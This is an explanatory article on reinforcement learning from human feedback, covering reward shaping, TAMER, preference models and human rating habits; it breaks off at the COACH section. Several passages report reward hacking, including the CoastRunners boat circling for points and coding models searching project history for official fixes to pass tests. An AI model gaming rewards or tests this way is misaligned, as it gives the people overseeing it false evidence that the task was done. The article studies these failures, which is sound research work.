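# Learning reward functions from continuous human feedback: how it is done, and whether the resulting values are reliable and natural

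## Reward, human feedback and the three questions to be answered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Classically, an engineer writes the rule for calculating that reward, the reward function, before training begins. This works for board games, where winning is easy to define, but much less well for a household robot or a program that answers people's questions, because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes the result good.

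Researchers have therefore developed methods in which people supply the reward by judging what the agent does. Sometimes they give all their judgements before training begins. With continuous human feedback, they keep judging while the agent trains, and its reward changes in response. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), learning from human feedback differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because a person defines the objective and keeps refining it, whereas an engineer would have fixed it in advance.

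### The reinforcement learning loop

Training runs in a loop. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, which gives a probability to each available action in each state.

Rewards that come later count for less. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the next, and so on. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

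Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel along a corridor, with a marker on the floor one step ahead and a desk one step beyond the marker. Reaching the desk earns 1 and ends the task, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot walks straight to the desk, its second action earns the reward and the return is 0.9. If it takes ten extra steps first, the return is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Training therefore favours the direct route, even without an explicit instruction to hurry. The robot starts with more or less random steps and occasionally reaches the desk, and training makes the actions that led there more probable.

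Researchers call the expected return from a state its "value". The word also means a moral principle, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers in this field use both senses without always distinguishing them. The training algorithm computes expected returns, while the values people hope to teach an agent are moral principles.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

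In a long corridor the robot would almost never find the desk by chance. Engineers often deal with this by adding smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Suppose they give the robot 0.3 each time it steps onto the marker. Walking straight to the desk now returns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Stepping on and off the marker forever returns 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.81 + … ≈ 1.58, so the best policy under the new reward never delivers the parcel.

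OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a very similar case in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish the race, but players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used that score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based", which means roughly that leaving a place takes away the reward the agent got for arriving there. The agent in the corridor would then gain nothing by pacing on and off the marker.

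Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and it still occurs. Developers now train coding models by rewarding them for passing a test suite. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave such models hard problems in an environment that leaked no answers. Nearly every model still searched for one, for example by looking through the project's history for the official fix. Gui infers that the models had learned this shortcut in earlier training environments that did leak answers. The records of the models' behaviour are consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it on their own.

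OpenAI's researchers suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. A spectator can see that the boat is not racing, even if they could not have written a scoring rule without loopholes.

### Learned rewards and fresh feedback

People cannot watch every action, so most current methods train a reward model to stand in for them. A reward model is a learned reward function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour. Engineers adjust the network until the behaviour that people preferred gets the higher numbers. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before, with the reward model's number as the reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the policy is the language model itself. Lambert notes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of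 preference into one number, and that those preferences change over time.

When the judgements arrive makes a large difference. Offline feedback is a fixed collection that people supply before the policy trains. Online feedback arrives during training and concerns what the agent does now. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules for training a language model on choices between two answers:

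- Offline: collect all the choices on answers from the starting model, fit the reward model, then train the policy.
- Periodic: collect 400 batches of 64 choices, train a reward model and a policy on everything gathered so far, let the new policy write the next answers, and repeat.
- Online: adjust both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64.

The best online method, which also selected the answers most worth asking about, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices and also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of fresh data for a judge whose choices are unaffected by fatigue or changing preferences.

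The advantage comes largely from on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the agent being trained. As the policy's answers improve, judges compare the new answers and assess the distinctions that now matter. Fixed comparisons cannot do this, and they may miss ranking errors that appear only in newer answers. Online training is also limited because it depends on what the learner produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) observes, so judges never see a good answer that the policy never gives.

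A reward model is most trustworthy near the behaviour that people judged. Engineers therefore need to measure how far a policy has moved, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. If the old policy gave each of two answers half the time and the new one gives them 90 and 10 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37; at 99 and 1 percent it is about 0.64. It is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the new policy gives an answer that the old one never gave.

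Many methods train the policy to maximise the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution given by Chen and colleagues is to multiply each answer's old probability by e raised to the power reward/β, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a small error in the reward model can therefore determine almost everything the agent does. The divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, which doesn't determine whether it has improved or got worse.

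### From Turing's child machine to language models

Alan Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult's. A punishment signal would make the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely to. Turing taught one simple machine a few things this way, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. One difficulty he saw was that the amount of information a pupil can get from rewards and punishments alone is limited by how many are given, so he also wanted a language for giving orders. Another was that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine.

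Half a century later, a program called Cobot learned from the feedback of many people. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, placed it in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. It also counted, at a lower weight, gestures that users already made to one another, such as hugs and spanks. Cobot credited all feedback to the latest action it had chosen. Some of this feedback was meant for other behaviour, because Cobot also answered users' questions and they did not always distinguish those answers from its chosen actions.

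Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Participation was very uneven, with 218 users giving feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 giving it 50 times or more. Isbell and colleagues had expected this, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room, so that no enthusiast could dominate. For most users Cobot learned almost nothing. For the most active one, who gave feedback 594 times, it learned to choose word games with probability 0.99, and its behaviour shifted toward them whenever this user was present.

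Yet Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues suggest two reasons: users' preferences changed as the novelty wore off, and satisfied users stopped bothering to give feedback. To support the second, they cite two dedicated trainers who gave less feedback even as Cobot came to match their preferences, but these trainers may simply have lost interest in training. Either way, average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, no longer showed how well Cobot was doing.

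In later work, people taught robots and simulated agents directly, through methods such as TAMER (2009), which learns from live ratings. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on comparisons that people made during training, and developers then applied the approach to language models, including ChatGPT. More recently, David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed agents that learn from long experience, using rewards that users adjust through their feedback.

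### Reliable, natural, adopted

If average reward cannot settle whether such training has worked, something else must. There are three separate things to find out.

The learned reward is reliable to the extent that optimising it gives behaviour that people still judge good, including in situations that no one judged during training. The CoastRunners score failed this test because the agent pursued it very effectively but did not behave as people wanted.

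The question of naturalness applies to both the feedback signal and the learned reward. A signal is natural if people give it without special training, as LambdaMOO's users did when they hugged a program. A reward is natural if its rankings and trade-offs match the ones people make in ordinary situations. A natural signal does not guarantee a natural reward, since people may hug a program because it is funny when they want it to help them.

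One question is whether the agent has adopted the goal. An agent's adopted goal is the aim that best explains its behaviour, which may differ from the reward it was trained on.

Suppose a robot clears up a family's kitchen after dinner. Trained inspectors complete a forty-item checklist each evening, and the reward model learns to predict the total. The robot can satisfy every item at once, so the highest-scoring kitchen is one that the family likes, and the same holds in other homes. This reward is reliable, but it is not natural because nobody fills in such a list unprompted and because it counts a broken heirloom bowl and a stray teaspoon as one fault each. The robot also may not have adopted the intended goal. If tables in training held only dirty dishes, it may have learned simply to empty tables. It would then throw away homework that a child had left on the table, even though this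 would lower its reward.

In another case, the family responds with ordinary thanks and complaints, and the reward model ranks ordinary evenings exactly as they do, with the bowl mattering far more than the teaspoon. This reward is natural. But it is unreliable, because the model works from a camera and gives its highest score to hiding the dirty plates in a cupboard, which never happened on any evening the family judged. The robot may again have learned only to empty tables.

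A robot can also acquire the intended goal even when the reward is bad. Suppose a technician presses a reward button each time an object leaves the table. A robot that optimised this reward would put the homework in the bin, and it would be rewarded as much for smashing a bowl as for washing it. But a robot that began by imitating human helpers might still tidy as they do and leave the homework where it is. The intended goal would then explain its behaviour better than the reward does.

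Because the three can come apart like this, tests of the reward cannot replace tests of the agent. The whole task has these stages, of which 2 to 4 repeat for as long as training lasts:

1. Choose a signal that people can give: ratings, corrections, comparisons, or the reactions they show anyway as users.
2. Fit a reward to that signal.
3. Train the policy on the reward, with a limit on how far it moves.
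4. Decide when to ask people again, and about which behaviour.
5. Prevent the agent from earning reward by influencing its judges.
6. Arrange supervision for agents that act faster than people can follow.
7. Test whether the reward is reliable and natural, and separately which goal the agent has adopted.

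## What people mean when they reward an agent

A person watching a robot can press a button, move a slider, choose between two clips, take over the controls, write a comment or wince. These signals differ in how much effort they take and how much information they carry. What people mean by them is harder to determine, and a wrong guess can make the learned reward inaccurate even when everyone has answered carefully.

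### Six signals compared

| Signal | Effort | Information carried | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press (good or bad) | Very low: one tap while watching | One bit at most, with no reason given | The press comes late, or the person wants to encourage or guide the agent rather than judge it |
| Continuous slider | Low to moderate: the person must decide how good or bad | Many levels in principle, about five in practice | The person's standard shifts as the agent improves |
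| Comparison of two clips or answers | Moderate: the person must look at both | One bit at most: which is better, but not by how much | The engineer assumes the wrong basis for the choice |
| Takeover of the controls | High: constant attention and some skill | When the behaviour became unacceptable, and what the person would do instead | Late takeovers; inattention that looks like approval |
| Written comment | High for each comment | Reasons, conditions and instructions | Vague wording that software misreads |
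| Involuntary signal (face, brain activity) | Almost none, apart from the camera or electrodes | Roughly when something surprised or displeased the person | A reaction to something other than the agent; noisy measurement |

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give, but each one conveys little information. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out that a person who sees two bad clips can at best call them equal and cannot say that both are bad. Rating each clip "bad", "neutral" or "good" does convey this, and each rating can carry up to 1.6 bits. They also cite earlier work in which people found rating less mentally tiring than comparing.

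People often don't use the extra precision of a finer scale. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) gave people a continuous slider with five labeled points, and 79 percent of responses fell on or very near a label. In later experiments, they replaced the slider with five buttons.

### Rewards used to guide and encourage

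Early systems that learned from human rewards mostly fed the person's number into a standard algorithm, as if it had come from the environment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use the number the way such an algorithm assumes. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to make the reward about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

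Many of them tried anyway. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object that Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Since there was nothing to praise about an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as guidance about what to pick up next. In interviews, many participants confirmed that they had used rewards this way. But the algorithm applied every reward to what had just happened. If Sophie had just put down the spoon, a reward meant to get Sophie to pick up the bowl made putting down the spoon more likely.

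The rewards were also mostly positive, at 69.8 percent on average. Most participants already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its improvement alone does not explain this. Some participants said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

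This bias depends on the set-up. In the slider experiment by Ho and colleagues, people used rewards and punishments about equally. They had to respond to every move, whereas Sophie's teachers chose when to respond. People may therefore be more inclined to give feedback when it is positive. An algorithm that adds up rewards counts silence as zero, so a good step that drew no comment scores lower than a mediocre one that drew mild praise. An agent that receives praise at most steps may also collect more reward by continuing than by finishing.

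All but one of the participants still succeeded in teaching Sophie the task, partly because they adapted. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Many people also stopped giving object rewards once they noticed that these had no special effect. According to *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, agents designed around these habits learned faster.

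### Rewards used as messages

A parent who gives a child candy for using the toilet may mean it as an incentive, hoping the child will want more candy, or as a message, expecting the child to conclude that using the toilet was the right thing to do. Ho and colleagues designed a dog-training game in which these two uses of reward call for different feedback.

The game takes place on a grid of nine tiles, where a path leads around a garden to a house. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different virtual dogs take one step each. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had said beforehand that the dog was supposed to reach the house, so they had understood the task. They may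 have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first.

Either kind of feedback works as a message but fails as an incentive, because a dog that wanted treats could keep collecting them by going around in circles and never enter the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with this flaw. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the same experiment, identified only one person whose feedback suited a dog that maximises reward. Yet most participants recognised that dogs might care about later treats. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which is the kind of trade that circling offers.

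The choice of rewards made little difference. Of 80 new participants, half used only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used only words. The flaw appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

People might still correct themselves if they saw a dog exploiting their feedback. To find out, Ho and colleagues had 180 people each train one of six learning programs, each shown on screen as a dog. Four programs tried to collect as much reward as possible, while the other two treated each response as evidence about which route the teacher wanted. After ten game days, all six kept mostly to the path, but only the last two consistently went into the house. People whose dogs were circling did not reduce their rewards for the steps along the way. If anything, they gave slightly more to the reward-collecting programs that planned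 ahead.

These programs could learn the task. In simulations, a teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the house, and otherwise only punished mistakes, succeeded with all six. Two more studies of 180 people each, one showing preschool children instead of dogs, again found that people had more trouble teaching the reward-collecting programs.

Sophie's teachers adapted and these people did not, perhaps because it is easier to notice that a message has no effect than that one's own praise is causing the problem. Ho and colleagues tested brief training sessions in a very small world, and an experienced dog trainer with more time might well work out the cause.

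### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

People give less praise as a learner improves. When 41 people trained a dog that Ho and colleagues had programmed to get better over several days, rewards for correct steps fell steadily, though they never reached zero. The teachers may have been getting tired, or they may have been judging each step against what they had come to expect.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated these explanations by showing everyone the same step after different histories. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a patch of green tiles. For the first two runs, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green tiles, some saw an alright dog that took an unnecessary detour around them, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route.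 In the third run every dog took the detour. Participants rated its first step on a slider from −50 to 50:

- After bad behaviour, the average rating was +9.8.
- After alright behaviour, it was −18.3.
- After good behaviour, it was −10.8.

The step was an improvement for the bad dog, and people rewarded it. For the alright dog, it was the same detour as before, and people punished it at least as much as they punished the good dog's decline, though the difference between the two averages is not statistically significant. Individual ratings varied widely within each group, but fatigue cannot explain why people rewarded the step in one group and punished it in the others.

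Suppose an engineer fits a reward to ratings collected throughout training, half from the bad-dog period and half from the good-dog period. The average for this step is (9.8 − 10.8)/2 = −0.5, so the reward model learns that the step is nearly neutral, which no group of teachers thought. The ratings make more sense as answers to the question "Is this better than what you usually do?", which is how MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm treats them.

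Another way to deal with changing standards is to let the rating categories change during training, as Kharyal and colleagues do. Early on, when nearly everything the agent does is poor, raters get several categories for different degrees of poor. Once better behaviour appears, the method merges these into a single low category. This keeps the scale useful. However, their proof that the method can recover the person's true reward assumes that ratings are free of noise and always follow the same underlying order, unlike the ratings that MacGlashan and colleagues' participants gave.

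### Earned reward and regret

Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty because the person sees both clips at once, but people still need some basis for choosing between them. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent earned more reward, according to a reward function they have in mind but cannot write down.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge an agent's behavior by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. In a world without chance, the regret of a clip is the most reward the agent could have earned from the start of the clip, minus the sum of what it earned during the clip and the most it could still earn afterwards. A clip with only optimal actions has a regret of zero.

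The two can point in opposite directions, as in this example adapted from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). A delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from its reward, each coin adds 1 and then disappears, and arriving adds 50. Driving straight there would earn 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin each time. In clip B, it makes two moves toward the destination and finds no coins.

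| | Clip A: two coins | Clip B: toward the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned in the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Most it can still earn | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 43 | 45 |
| Regret (45 minus the total) | 2 | 0 |

Someone who judges by earned reward prefers A by 2 points, while someone who judges by regret prefers B by 2 points. The usual formula for converting a point difference into a probability gives the first person an 88 percent chance of choosing A and the second an 88 percent chance of choosing B.

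To test whether regret or earned reward better describes people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game of this kind, with all the payoffs in dollars, and then had them compare pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for earned reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 percent to the choice a person made, and the earned-reward model about 54 percent. The advantage is modest, and both models leave a good deal of human choice unexplained.

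Pairs of clips with the same gap in earned reward give more direct evidence. In these pairs, people's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had changed between the start and end of each clip, which earned reward does not include.

Assuming regret also produced better fitted rewards when data was scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, it led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming earned reward did. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the earned-reward model, and without them that model produced driving that was worse than random.

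### When the engineer assumes the wrong one

Suppose that people choose clip B because of its low regret, but the software assumes that they choose by earned reward. The fitted reward must then make B's two moves worth more than A's, although the true payoffs are −1 for each of B's moves and 0 for each of A's. The software has learned a score for how good each move is on the current map. This score is called the "optimal advantage", and it equals regret with the sign reversed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about the error of treating this score as a reward.

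An accurate score of this kind does no harm while the map stays the same, because the best route scores 0 and every other route scores less. If the destination moved across town, though, a van following the true payoffs would still reach it, while a van following scores based on the old map would go to the old address. The engineer would not catch this problem by testing on the original map, because the reward would look accurate in every test there.

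Even when people really do choose by earned reward, their choices can fail to reveal errors in the fitted reward. Suppose every move in a task gives a reward of −1 until the van arrives. If the fitted reward is too high by 2 on every move, each move gives +1, and the best policy is never to arrive. But when two clips have the same number of moves, the error raises both totals equally, so every comparison comes out as before. Knox and colleagues show that no amount of such data can reveal the mistake. In their experiments, the earned-reward model did catastrophically badly in such tasks until they added a workaround. Choices based on regret do reveal the mistake, because they depend on whether approaching the destination was a good decision.

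Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances and a safe option that pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. A person who consistently ranks outcomes puts winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so an engineer cannot learn from these rankings whether the agent should gamble. Someone who goes by regret judges the decision rather than the result, so with a prize of 11 they prefer the gamble even in a clip where it lost.

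The distinction hardly matters for many language models, because the judge compares two complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows them. It does matter for robots, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter for language models that learn from longer sequences of decisions.

### Training people to fit the model

Engineers can also keep the software's assumption and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game, steering separate groups to base their answers on either earned reward or regret.

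In the first experiment, people saw each clip's earned reward or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. In groups of about 40, choices shifted clearly toward whichever one was shown. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method has no practical use because anyone who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward function.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next taught people to work out one of the two quantities themselves, with practice and corrections. With 10 people per group, both types of training changed people's choices in the intended direction. The rewards fitted to those choices improved for regret but got worse for earned reward, which they attribute to the gaps in earned-reward data.

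An engineer would normally have to train people on one task and collect judgements on another. When participants moved to a new spaceship game, training in earned reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had worn people out, and participants in the regret group did report more difficulty concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because in the new game untrained people already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the earned-reward model.

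The easiest change was to reword the question. One group of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?", another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift in choices, and it was small. In a version of the game with an element of chance, none of the new questions shifted choices significantly toward the model it was meant to favour, and one shifted them toward a different model.

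Fitted rewards often improved after these changes, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test, and the groups were small. Rewording the question is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort, as long as the engineer checks which way the answers moved.

### Faces and brain signals

Involuntary signals, such as frowns, seem to avoid this problem because people don't produce them to train a robot. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a brain response called an error-related potential within about half a second of a person noticing a mistake. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews the use of brain activity as feedback and considers it alongside algorithms such as COACH, which were designed for ordinary ratings.

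These signals do not contain deliberate guidance or encouragement, but they are still ambiguous in other ways. A person's response to a mistake depends on what they expected, so it probably shifts with the agent's past behaviour, as the dog trainers' ratings did. It also does not show what was wrong. A smile is even harder to interpret, because it may mean approval, amusement or embarrassment, and may have nothing to do with the agent.

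The software that decodes the signal also makes errors. Suppose it correctly classifies 80 percent of mistakes and 80 percent of good actions, and the agent makes a mistake in one action out of ten. Out of 100 actions, the decoder flags 8 of the 10 mistakes and 18 of the 90 good actions, so more than two-thirds of the actions it flags are fine. Averaging over many repetitions helps if the errors are random, but not if a harmless action, such as a sudden movement, startles people every time. For these reasons, an involuntary signal is better used to choose which moments to ask a person about than as the reward itself.

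### Natural signals and accurate rewards

A natural signal does not in itself make the reward more accurate. Ho and colleagues' participants gave much the same spontaneous feedback to all six programs, and the result depended on whether the program treated that feedback as a message or as reward to accumulate. Engineers can gather natural signals easily, but more data does not correct a wrong interpretation. For example, averaging thousands of ratings from the bad-dog and good-dog periods would make the estimate more precise, but the average would still be meaningless.

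It usually makes sense to adapt the software to people before trying to train them. Untrained people already tend to judge by regret. Training them to calculate regret tired them and did not make their choices in a new game fit it any better. Training is more reasonable when professional raters do the same narrow task for months, although their judgements may then reflect the training more than their ordinary preferences.

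All these experiments provide limited evidence about values because the researchers chose the goal (a cake, a house or a delivery) and then measured how well people conveyed it. People expressing their own wishes may behave differently, especially if they know that a machine is learning from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm in the system they were training. Such feedback may accurately convey how people sincerely think a machine should behave but be a poor guide to how they behave themselves.

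## Learning from live ratings and corrections

When someone watches an agent in real time and presses a button, the software has to work out which action they were reacting to and what the press should change. The agent may have taken several more actions before the press. The person may stop pressing because they are satisfied, are bored or have left the room.

### TAMER step by step

Many later methods build on TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, assumed that a person who presses "good" has already taken the action's later consequences into account. If so, the agent doesn't need to work them out. It only has to predict which action the person would praise most, and take it. Each time the agent acts, it goes through this cycle:

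1. Add up the presses since the last action, with +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".
2. If there were any, estimate which recent actions they refer to, and adjust the reward model so that its predictions for those actions move toward the total.
3. If there were none, leave the reward model alone.
4. Predict the reward for every action available now, and take the one with the highest prediction.

Step 3 fixes one of the problems with adding up people's rewards, which was that silence counted as a score of zero. Each press adjusts the model only a little and recent presses count most, because Knox and Stone expected people to raise their standards as the agent improved. The cycle contains no deliberate trial and error. If the agent keeps doing something wrong, the person's punishments lower the predicted reward for that action until another one looks better. This can fail when the person doesn't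 know about the best action.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game. The best program that learned without a teacher eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games, and it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

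Another 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Over 20 attempts, these agents needed less total time on average than two tuned versions of a standard reinforcement learning program, but agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than one of those versions. The four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. In both games, live ratings helped most at the start of learning, when a program on its own has almost no information to guide it.

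### Matching a press to an action

The Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could rate each placement. The Mountain Car agents acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. For such tasks, Knox and Stone spread each rating over several recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. They assume nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds.

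Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds, and a person rates its actions by pressing a button after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. An action that began less than 0.2 seconds before the press is too recent to get any credit. The three actions before it cover the whole range of possible delays, so each gets a third of the credit.

Suppose the person pressed "good" (+1), and the reward model currently predicts 0.3 for one of these three actions and 0 for the other two. The weighted prediction is 0.1, so the error is 0.9. If the model stores a separate number for each action and the step size is 0.5, each number rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.15. The person was probably praising only one of the actions. That action will be in the window nearly every time they praise it, while its neighbours will vary, so its number should rise the most over many presses, unless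 another action always occurs with it, in which case the method cannot separate the two.

The assumed delay between an action and its feedback has to suit the task. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people taught an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. Most trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. Spreading credit evenly over delays of up to four seconds worked better than using a curve from the original TAMER work that peaks at about 0.3 seconds. That curve gives less than 1 percent of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, so the throw would have received almost none. The comparison involved only nine people using one setting and eight using the other.

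### Learning from screen images

TAMER's original reward model was linear. It multiplied each feature of the situation by a weight and added the results. A linear model works if an engineer supplies useful features, such as the height of a Tetris column, but not if the agent sees only a picture. Warnell and colleagues gave the Bowling agent two screen images at a time, a total of 51,200 numbers.

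Deep TAMER uses a neural network as the reward model and makes two changes so that a person can train it quickly. First, before anyone gives feedback, part of the network is trained on images from random play to compress each image into 100 numbers. The person's ratings then only have to train the small remaining part. Second, the software stores each rating with the actions it might refer to, and the network keeps learning from these records between ratings. People pressed a button to give a rating about once every 25 time steps, while the network learned from stored ratings every 10.

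Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and by the end six of the nine played better than their own trainers. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, but those agents failed to learn a useful policy. People can evidently recognise a good shot that they could not make themselves. Bowling makes this unusually easy, however, because trainers can judge each shot within a few seconds by how many pins fall.

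### Why TAMER ignores the future

Always taking the action with the highest predicted reward amounts to using a discount factor of 0. A standard reinforcement learning agent could use the same reward model to plan ahead, but planning ahead can make the agent's behaviour much worse when the reward comes from people.

Suppose a trainer gives +1, +1 and −1 for the three steps of a loop that returns the agent to its starting point. The agent can reach the goal only from that point, in one step that earns 5 and ends the task. With discount factor γ, circling forever is worth (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³). This is about 4.0 when γ is 0.9, so the agent finishes the task. It is about 34 when γ is 0.99, so the agent circles. When γ is 1, the value of circling is infinite, so no finite goal reward would make the agent finish.

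In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) call this the "positive circuits" problem and argue that it is common because people are generous with praise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total. Knox and Stone then used the reward model from each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers to train new agents with various discount factors.

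With a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top in the time allowed under any of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible result. With 0.99, the same happened for 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched agents trained with five of the models, and all five were going around in circles. Many agents performed well at first and then got worse as they learned to collect more reward. For every trainer, the agent with a discount factor of 1 earned more predicted human reward than the one with a discount factor of 0, even though it failed at the task.

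The trainers had worked with agents that ignored future rewards, so their feedback may have suited such agents. People training a farsighted agent might learn to reward it differently, but engineers cannot rely on this, because the participants who taught virtual dogs to walk to a house did not reduce their praise when the dogs circled.

Earlier projects had mostly avoided the problem by discounting future rewards steeply, apparently without noticing the pattern. Cobot used a discount factor of 0.7 and Sophie used 0.75. A team training a prosthetic arm controller used 0.99, but the controller acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 percent of its value.

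Because a TAMER agent ignores the future, it can fail when something blocks its usual route to the goal. Its reward model predicts how the person would rate each action but doesn't represent the purpose of the task. A farsighted agent with an accurate reward for reaching the goal could plan another route. A TAMER agent can only choose the steps it predicts the person would praise, and the person may never have rated the steps of a detour.

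### COACH: ratings as a measure of improvement

TAMER treats a rating as a score for an action, but people rate an action partly by comparing it with what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, around this habit. It treats each rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

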